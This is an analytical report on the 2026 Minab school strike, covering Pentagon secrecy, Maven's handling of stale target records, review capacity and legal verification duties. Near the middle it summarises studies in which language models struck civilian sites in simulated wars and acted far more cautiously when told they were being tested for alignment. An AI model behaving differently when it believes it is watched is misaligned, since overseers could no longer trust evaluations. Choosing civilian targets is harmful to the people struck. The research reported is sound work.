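Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. An official told Frankel anonymously that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit its intended target and what it damaged. Cohen's sources said that the findings already pointed to American responsibility.

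President Trump told reporters on 7 March, with Hegseth standing beside him, that the strike "was done by Iran." Two days later, when asked why nobody else in his administration was saying so, he replied that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's findings. On the weekend of 7 March, Hegseth said on television only that the military was still investigating and that it never targets civilians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

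By 11 March the military had opened a formal investigation. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the inquiry "complex" and promised to publish the findings when it was done. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on 19 June that the inquiry was in its final stages. By then the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guards' base, but had not formally admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars.

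An official defended the delay to CNN, saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which Central Command needed to examine further. This is plausible, given the 2019 note and the separate databases. But it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish a preliminary account, since it had already established responsibility for the strike.

A second dispute concerns the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, and CNN's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources insisted that they could have.

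The official has a point, because the DIA had supplied the faulty data and so was not the ideal body to judge what went wrong. But the third stage does not assign blame, and investigators could have used its results as evidence. CNN's sources suggested a political motive. A year earlier, a similar DIA assessment had undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources believed senior leaders did not want a repeat. No document has confirmed their interpretation.

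The secrecy also kept information from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it to avoid a similar mistake. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing the people involved. If the warnings about old data applied to the whole target list, other outdated records may have remained in use for months.

Trump's account kept changing. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), but late that month he told reporters he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated, and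 doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school had been "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished findings the same month.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff not to release the report until after the congressional elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had already been nearly finished for months, according to a Crust News summary of the story.

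The Pentagon had still not published the report in mid-October, and its status after that is unclear. On 17 November, two weeks after the elections, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began a legal assessment of the strike in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, based on "the available evidence". That wording is consistent with the report still being secret, but does not prove it.

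## What happens to an old record inside an AI targeting system?

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the school in Minab. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what the software does with a target record. The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds Maven.

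### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. Every US combatant command now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says the system has replaced six to ten older ones.

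Computer-vision software searches satellite images and live drone video for possible targets and puts a yellow box around each one. Analysts then confirm or reject each detection. Stanley says commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

Maven also merges data from many sources. Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. An expert quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) calls the system "essentially an overlay" because it layers sensor data, satellite imagery and troop positions. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Maven generates potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with military databases such as those of the DIA, the agency that supplied the school's military label.

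Once a user picks a target in Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Maven's ranking of weapons is better documented than its ranking of targets.

Language models do several jobs in the system. Palantir's documents describe tools for querying uploaded files and building assistants that can use an organisation's own data. Claude also scans and summarises documents, according to Semafor. A former technology chief for Maven said such models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. But Defense One reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps the other parts of the system work together.

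The gains in speed seem large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Merging the data could therefore give analysts much more time to check targets, unless commanders use that time to attack more targets.

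### What is not public

The Pentagon has not published how Maven ranks targets, how often its labels are wrong, or whether it shows users the age of the evidence behind a record. It is also unclear how many of the targets in Iran came from lists people had prepared earlier.

Even the choice of language model is in dispute. CSIS writes that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to then, and that it was not publicly known which company would supply them next. But Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that Grok, a model from xAI, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that forces attacked within 96 hours. If those reports are right, a language model may have picked targets even if Claude did not.

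### The label arrives with the record

The walled compound from the earlier sections has become a school, but its record still has the code for naval storage. Maven imports that record. When a commander asks for naval facilities, the software searches by type and includes the school in the results. If the commander has made the enemy navy a priority, the school moves up the list. No step in this process requires a person or any software to look at the building.

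Object detection may not help catch an outdated record. Semafor reports that the military designed most of its AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file. If software searches a schoolyard and finds no missile launchers, nobody has a reason to question the site's label, because a storage depot might have none either.

Pentagon officials say Maven cannot correct the official databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a short article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting. This is a sensible safeguard, because an automated mistake could otherwise spread to every connected system. But it means an analyst who notices a playground on Maven's map still has to get the organisation responsible for the record to change it. Until then, anyone who uses the database gets the old label.

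Merging data also cannot supply a correction that is missing from the merged sources. An analyst recorded the changes at Minab in 2019 in a tool with no link to the target database, and it is not publicly known whether that tool fed Maven. If it did, Maven held both the old label and the analyst's note, but nobody connected them. Otherwise, Maven drew on well over a hundred sources but not the one containing the correction.

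### A new date on old evidence

Suppose a satellite image of the compound arrives this morning and Maven attaches it to the record. A user might then see today's date next to a function code based on a photograph from 2012. The image is new and the code matches the database, but it would be a mistake to treat the image's date as the date when someone last identified the building.

If 2% of military buildings passed into civilian use each year, a rate invented for illustration, the chance that a building had changed would be 2% after one year and about 25% after 14 years (1 − 0.98¹⁴). A reviewer who mistook 14-year-old evidence for year-old evidence would underestimate the risk about twelvefold.

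Public sources do not describe how Maven displays dates, so this is a general danger of merging data, not a known fault of the software. Merging could also help, because a user who sees the new image beside the old description on one screen is more likely to notice that they don't match than one who has to fetch them from two systems.

### A summary without its sources

In 2012, an analyst might have written that the compound was probably a naval store, judging from a single image, and that nobody knew who used the northern building. A language model asked for a one-line description could reduce this to "naval storage compound". That description would omit the source, the date and the analyst's doubts, which a reviewer needs to decide whether to look again. A check for made-up facts would not catch the omission because the model would have invented nothing.

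Woodcock and Dorsey argue that integrated displays hide many layers of processing and make it hard for users to ask where information came from. They are describing such systems in general and do not cite evidence from Maven's own screens.

Developers can design systems to guard against this problem. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a study with image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force, requires that an analyst be able to trace every conclusion to its source in the doctrine. This is easier with doctrine than with targets, because a manual has page numbers, while a description of a building may have passed through several databases before a model receives it.

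### Three copies of one source

A summary can also come to be treated as a separate source. If someone files the one-line description, two documents now list the compound as a naval store, and a copy of the record in a planning system makes three. Anyone who counts these as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

Suppose a building is as likely to be civilian as military, and three sources report that it is military. Each report is five times as likely if the building is military as it is if the building is civilian. If the sources are independent, these ratios multiply, and the odds that the building is military become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1. If all three reports repeat the same old record, the odds are only 5 to 1, because the repeats add no evidence.

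| Evidence | Odds of "military" | Probability of "military" | Expected civilian buildings per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 |
| One source | 5 to 1 | 83% | 167 |
| Three copies of that source | 5 to 1 | 83% | 167 |
| Three independent sources | 125 to 1 | 99% | 8 |

The difference between 83% and 99% means that the building is 21 times as likely to be civilian as the reviewer thinks. Real sources often fall in between. For example, two analysts who study the same photograph can catch each other's mistakes, but neither can learn anything that the photograph does not show.

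Counting copies as separate evidence also makes people too slow to change their minds. Suppose a new report favours "school" over "military" by ten to one. A reviewer who had correctly put the odds that the building is military at 5 to 1 would lower them to 1 to 2, or 33%, and would surely stop the attack. A reviewer who had counted the copies would go from 125 to 1 down to 12.5 to 1, or about 93%, and might dismiss the new report as a mistake.

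The Chinese embassy's old address had spread through the Belgrade databases in much the same way. No public evidence shows that Maven counts copies as confirmation, or that anyone did so for Minab. But a system that merges many databases will probably hold many copies, and unless it records where each entry came from, neither the software nor its users can distinguish copies from independent entries.

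### Did AI help cause the Minab strike?

People who disagree about this are often answering different questions: why the building had a military label, why it was on the first day's target list, or why nobody caught the mistake.

Human error best explains the label. The building stopped being part of the naval base between 2013 and 2017, so the label is probably older than Maven. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame and thought it unlikely. Semafor's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists long before a war. Semafor argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

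This evidence has limits. The officials were describing preliminary findings, less than two weeks after the strike. Semafor's sources were partly explaining how such a site would normally get onto a list, and did not claim to have traced how this one did. Some software could have found the school, but that does not show what Maven did.

In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI than earlier accounts had. They said that Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This could be consistent with the earlier accounts. According to Kaine's letter, the school was on preselected lists of verified targets, and Maven may have drawn its recommendations from those lists.

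David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that settles little, because Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered the attack.

Crootof blames the way the Pentagon chooses targets. She argues that AI can repeat old mistakes faster and on a larger scale, but that careful design can limit most of these risks. She also says the department had abandoned practices meant to prevent such strikes. The earlier American strikes in Afghanistan support her view, since they went wrong in similar ways without this software. Her argument does not depend on AI having played a part in the Minab strike, which was still unconfirmed when she wrote in April.

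Woodcock and Dorsey reject the choice between human and machine error. They argue that people and software make targeting decisions together, so an officer who relies on a display has not made a purely human mistake. On this view, Maven contributed to the strike by carrying old data into decisions quickly and removing pauses in which someone might have had doubts, even if it did not misidentify the school. In March, Defense One similarly inferred from the lack of validation that targets were being selected faster than they could be verified.

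A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about facility records that had not been reviewed for years. He also said that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, the agency tolerated a known problem. But it could have done that without any AI, so his testimony does not show that Maven made things worse.

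The best argument for AI's influence may be the number of targets. If Maven really allowed ten times as many strikes, US forces without it might have hit about 100 targets on the first day, and one building beside a base in a small city might not have been among them, though they might still have struck it later. Woodcock and Dorsey's argument also has the weakness that no evidence could count against it. If people and software always produce decisions together, AI contributes to every mistake in any force that uses it, whatever the software did.

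Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", in a statement quoted by Erfan. It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying this, but its claim about the underlying data is hard to dispute, because the DIA manages the database. Whether Palantir was responsible for identifying deficiencies depends on what the contract required and what the company told users to expect, and neither is public. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks intelligence, which suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that the company had promised one before the strike.

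### Which logs would decide it?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. A truthful "no" would not rule out a role for Maven, because it could have ranked the school, or its output could have reassured a reviewer, without identifying the school as a target. The following records would be more useful than an answer.

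| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the target record | Who assigned the military code, who renewed it, and on what evidence |
| Nomination lists, with times | Whether staff chose the school before Maven recommended it |
| Maven's import and ranking logs | Which version of the record it used, and why the site ranked where it did |
| Saved copies of the display | Which dates, images and warnings reviewers could see |
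| User activity logs | Who opened the record, for how long, and which images they viewed |
| Language-model questions and answers | Whether a summary left out a date or a doubt |

If planners nominated the school from an old list before Maven ranked anything, the officials who blamed human error were largely right. If the school first appeared in Maven's recommendations, the software contributed directly to the strike, even though the label came from elsewhere. If reviewers saw a recent date beside the old label, the design of the display was a cause that neither the DIA nor the reviewers fully controlled. The logs might support more than one of these accounts.

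The Pentagon may already have gathered many of these records for its unpublished inquiry.

### How do language models treat civilian sites in tests?

Researchers have tested public language models in simulated wars, though not the versions inside Maven. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and could choose up to three actions per country each turn. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military, dual-use and civilian sites. Each model played 30 simulations, 10 each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

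All three models attacked civilian sites. Their violation rates, which appear to be the share of simulations with at least one such strike, ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian sites per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Even Llama's average was only about 1.4% of the 252 actions allowed per simulation. But the menu described these targets in terms such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital", so unclear descriptions don't explain the strikes.

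The expected harm from the models' choices also rose as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, based on three real incidents, and the average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Three incidents are too few for a realistic estimate, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing models and turns. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

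A more recent test, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), gave 21 models 519 prompts based on the US military's law-of-war guidance, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. It found large differences in how well the models followed the rules, and what it calls systematic failures. So the choice of model may matter a good deal when the Pentagon replaces one supplier with another.

In Drinkall's simulations, the menu always gave the true type of each target, so a model that refused every strike on a target labelled as civilian would have made no civilian strikes. The same model could still recommend striking the school compound, because the compound's outdated record lists it as "naval storage". To test for that mistake, researchers would have to give a model a wrong label along with some evidence against it, and check whether it detects the error.

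They would also have to be careful how they presented the test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. In half of the 12,800 trials, one extra sentence in the prompt told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut average willingness from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 100, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included. The experiment was about starting wars, not choosing targets, but it suggests that a model could treat civilian sites more carefully in an obvious safety test than in a command centre.

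## Can human review keep pace with faster target generation?

An outdated label in an AI targeting system does no harm if a reviewer catches it before the strike. How likely reviewers are to catch it depends heavily on how many targets they receive and how long they have to check each one.

### How fast do armed forces produce targets?

NATO attacked just over 900 targets in its 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, or about 12 a day. Published figures for AI-assisted targeting are far higher, but they count different things (staff, decisions, suspects or sites hit).

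The evidence from US exercises is mostly about staffing. For example, 20 soldiers using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported in August 2024 that passing on a target now took under a minute. It also quoted *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco's study of the exercises, which said the ultimate goal was to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Woodcock and Dorsey mention an ambition to generate 1,000 targets an hour. This may be a looser version of the same goal, since many tactical decisions don't involve choosing a target.

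In Gaza, the Israeli military has used Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which scores people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. A reader comment on Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), quotes the passage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts 100 targets a year from human analysts with 50 a day from an AI system, but only as an illustration.

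| Setting and date | Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exercises, 2023–24 | About 20 people matched more than 2,000 | Staff | CSIS |
| US Army goal, August 2024 | 1,000 an hour | Tactical decisions | Probasco |
| Gaza, late 2023 | More than 37,000 in the early weeks | Targets Lavender identified | *Black Box Warfare* |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
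| Iran, early in the war | About 5,000 in 96 hours | Targets attacked | Woodcock and Dorsey |
| Iran, after three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | Targets | Al-Monitor |
| Iran, first 38 days | More than 13,000 | Targets struck, by a White House count of 8 April | Klare |

The Iran figures are hard to reconcile. The White House total averages about 340 targets a day. But 5,000 targets in the first four days and 500 a day after the third week would add up to about 13,500 even without any strikes in between. Some sources may be including Israeli strikes or counting several aimpoints at one site as separate targets.

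### How much work is the checking?

The time an analyst needs to check one target is not public. Suppose it takes two hours to read the target's folder, compare new and old images, and search public sources. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 analysts.

A cell of 20 people has 160 working hours in an eight-hour shift. If it handles 1,000 targets, it has less than ten minutes for each, and the same people also have to find the targets and choose the weapons. A cell of 2,000 would have 16 hours per target, though much of that time would be spent gathering data. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the smaller cell could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

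Formal vetting by the intelligence agencies is slower still. Under the Joint Staff's 2016 standards, a command should send about 20 candidates per session, so 1,000 candidates would fill 50 sessions. Running these one after another, at ten working days each, would take the agencies about two years. Even at the expedited rate of 48 hours per session, they would need 100 days. They could run sessions in parallel, but only with more analysts.

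However, a command can check fixed sites long before an attack. Even if each check took two hours, ten analysts could check 1,000 sites in five weeks.

Reviewers have less time for targets that software finds during the war, and for the final check before a strike. Giving all 1,000 targets a two-hour check in the last 48 hours would take 125 people on each of the two days. Over the 38-day campaign, checking 13,000 targets for two hours each would have taken about 86 people a day. The Pentagon had hired nearly twice that number to work on civilian harm before it cut those jobs in 2025.

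### How many mistakes would get through?

Let *N* be the number of targets, *s* the share whose records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and *d* the chance that review catches such an error. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

*N* × *s* × (1 − *d*).

The values below are illustrative and do not come from any real campaign.

| | Slow production | Fast production, same review | Fast production, weaker review |
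|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a day (*N*) | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share wrongly recorded (*s*) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that review catches an error (*d*) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Expected mistaken strikes a day | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |

In the slow campaign, forces would hit a wrongly recorded site about once every 20 days. In the fast campaign with weaker review, they would hit five a day. The fast campaign produces 20 times as many targets but 100 times as many mistakes, because reviewers miss half of the errors instead of a tenth. To keep mistakes at 0.05 a day while producing 1,000 targets, reviewers would have to catch 99.5% of errors, or the records would have to contain one-twentieth as many errors with reviewers still missing only a tenth of them.

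Speed matters less if the target list is fixed. A list of 13,000 targets with 1% of its records wrong would lead to 13 mistaken strikes if reviewers caught 90% of the errors and 65 if they caught half, however long the campaign lasted. A slower pace would reduce the number of mistaken strikes only if reviewers used the extra time to find more errors, or if the war ended before forces reached the end of the list.

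The formula also uses an average for *d*, but some errors are harder to catch than others. A record that has been wrong for nine years has already passed several reviews, so it will probably pass the next one too. Errors can also come in groups. If all the images of one province are old, reviewers may miss every changed building there.

The known cases give a rough figure for *s* × (1 − *d*), the share of targets that are both wrongly recorded and missed in review. The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, or about 0.1%, and the Pentagon's figure for 1999 was also about 0.1%. The slow campaign in the table has the same rate, but many other combinations of *s* and *d* would also produce it. Both figures count only discovered mistakes.

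### Do reviewers defer to the software?

Many critics expect *d* to fall because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's answer even when it is good.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

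In all the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of the AI, because the number of trials suggests that the figure includes cases in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

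Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%). That is sensible when the description is true. An approval stamp on a target record is a similar endorsement, but an outdated record can also have one.

*Black Box Warfare*, by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, has a larger and more realistic sample. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike threatened many civilians. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

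More detail would help with an outdated record only if it included something that contradicted the label, such as the date of the last image.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al., 2026) reports experiments conducted in 2024 for the Australian Army. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without software that labelled people and objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenarios, where participants trusted their own eyes. An analyst reviewing a distant building has much less information to judge from.

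Outside the military, studies of automation bias have had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs.

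Taken together, these experiments are good evidence that trained people do not simply approve whatever a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence about a long list of old targets, for several reasons:

- The advice in the cadet experiment was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. A reviewer whose list is 99% correct rarely sees an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation.
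- Each cadet judged ten aircraft, not hundreds of targets at the end of a long shift.
- The cadets could be misled only by wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, in which the software gives no warning and the person therefore doesn't look. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab, so this may be the more relevant kind of error.

### How long did Israeli officers spend on each Lavender target?

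Lavender gives each Palestinian a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. A former military leader who worked on the Israeli systems said another of them did a week's work in 30 minutes.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported, based on accounts from anonymous intelligence officers, that people approved Lavender's targets in as little as 20 seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, cites his report and Human Rights Watch, and adds that officers used the time mainly to confirm a demographic detail and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

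At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 people Lavender marked in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At two hours each, the work would take 9,250 shifts. But 20 seconds was the shortest review time reported, not the average, and Israeli forces did not attack everyone Lavender marked.

The Israeli military rejected the account at the time. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in Israeli deliberations on targets, told SIGNAL Media that a team weighs the intelligence, risks and legality of each attack, and that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations.

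Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. In the formula, a lower confidence threshold raises *s*, because more of the people on the list are there by mistake, while hurried review lowers *d*. Both may have happened. Israel has not published its thresholds or review times, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

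The officers approving targets may also have lacked the information they needed to check them properly. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate how analysts or software had derived their findings. Without knowing the sources, a commander who spent two hours reviewing a target might do little better than one who spent 20 seconds.

US commanders give similar assurances about human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI turned hours or days of work into seconds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both claims can be true without showing how many errors the humans catch.

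### The case for automation

Defenders of these systems argue that software does the tedious work and leaves people more time to check. Drew Cukor estimated that collecting data used to leave analysts only 3% of their time for analysis. If software halved the time spent on collection, that share would rise to more than 51%, or 17 times as much. The same analysts could then handle ten times as many targets and still study each for 1.7 times as long. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but the argument works even if they are quite inaccurate.

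Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, in a perfect world, military users could leave technical details to the software and spend more time on larger questions, including whether an attack is lawful. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that people and machines together would make fewer mistakes than either would alone, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

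Slow, human targeting also missed errors, which supports the defenders. The CIA held three meetings about the single target it nominated in 1999 and still chose the Chinese embassy. Staff had years to correct the entry for the school in Minab, and Semafor notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. In such cases *d* was low even when the work was slow, so it is unfair to compare AI with an imaginary past in which reviewers caught 90% of errors.

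People can also do harm by ignoring a machine's output. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Speed can even make information fresher, because a site has less time to change between detection and attack. But recent evidence can still mislead. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

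Software can also add errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since its early exercises, so these figures may be out of date. They also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and don't show whether the software can tell what a building is for.

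The most serious weakness in the case for automation is that commanders decide how to use the time it saves. They can spend longer checking each target, attack more targets, or use fewer people. The Army used fewer people in its exercises, and US forces attacked more targets in Iran. Neither choice necessarily leaves more time to check each target.

Shereshevsky considers scale a greater danger than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. The law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software weakens that practical limit. He acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that forces in a bitter war might cause just as much destruction without AI.

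### What data would show which effect is larger?

One comparison covers strikes in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. The figures come from Airwars and appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
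| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths per strike about 1.3-fold, so most of the increase in deaths came from more strikes. This counts against the claim that AI made the campaign safer, but does not prove that AI made it more dangerous. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

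A better comparison would separate the rate of mistakes per target, *s* × (1 − *d*), from the total number of mistakes. AI could lower the rate but raise the total. If software halved the rate while output rose twentyfold, each strike would be less likely to be a mistake, but there would be ten times as many mistaken strikes. Defenders of AI tend to cite accuracy per target and critics tend to cite total harm, so both could be right about the same campaign.

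The Pentagon could measure *d*, the share of errors reviewers catch, by adding test records with known errors to their lists in an exercise. Forty such records would be enough for a first estimate, because reviewers who catch 90% of errors would find about 36 and those who catch half would find about 20. Repeating the exercise at 50 and then 1,000 targets a day, with and without AI, would show how much speed affects *d* and whether AI helps.

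Measuring mistakes after real strikes takes far more data. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, investigators would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen strikes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would also need to know how old the evidence for each target was, how long each reviewer spent on it, and how often reviewers rejected a target. A falling rejection rate as the list grew would be a warning sign, unless the records had become more accurate.

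## Does using AI change what the law requires an attacker to check?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, does not mention software. The International Committee of the Red Cross's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* treats existing law as the starting point for military AI. UN member states endorsed that view in a 2024 resolution. The disagreement is over what the duty to verify requires in practice. Some lawyers argue that an attacker must check the AI system as well as the target. Two further arguments are that an attacker who chooses to move fast cannot use lack of time as an excuse, and that a check becomes compulsory once software makes it easy.

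### Must an attacker check the tool as well as the target?

Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that using AI adds to what the law requires an attacker to check. Commanders who attack from a distance usually rely on intelligence that other people gathered, but they still have to assess its reliability. Gbele reasons that if software now filters and labels that intelligence, they have to assess the software too. Having a person approve each strike is not enough if an opaque or poorly tested system produced the information that person sees.

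Gbele suggests that this duty could fall under either the duty to verify the target in Article 57(2)(a)(i) or the duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to take feasible precautions when choosing the means and methods of an attack. Verification fits a case like Minab better because the error there concerned the target itself, while the rule on means and methods aims to limit incidental harm to civilians.

An attacker could not judge from a single accuracy figure how likely a marked building is to be military. Suppose software recognises 90% of military buildings and wrongly marks 10% of civilian ones as military, so that it is 90% accurate wherever it is used. In a district where 500 of 1,000 buildings are military, it marks 500 as military, and 450 of them are. In a town where only 50 of 1,000 are military, it marks 140, of which only 45 (about 32%) are military.

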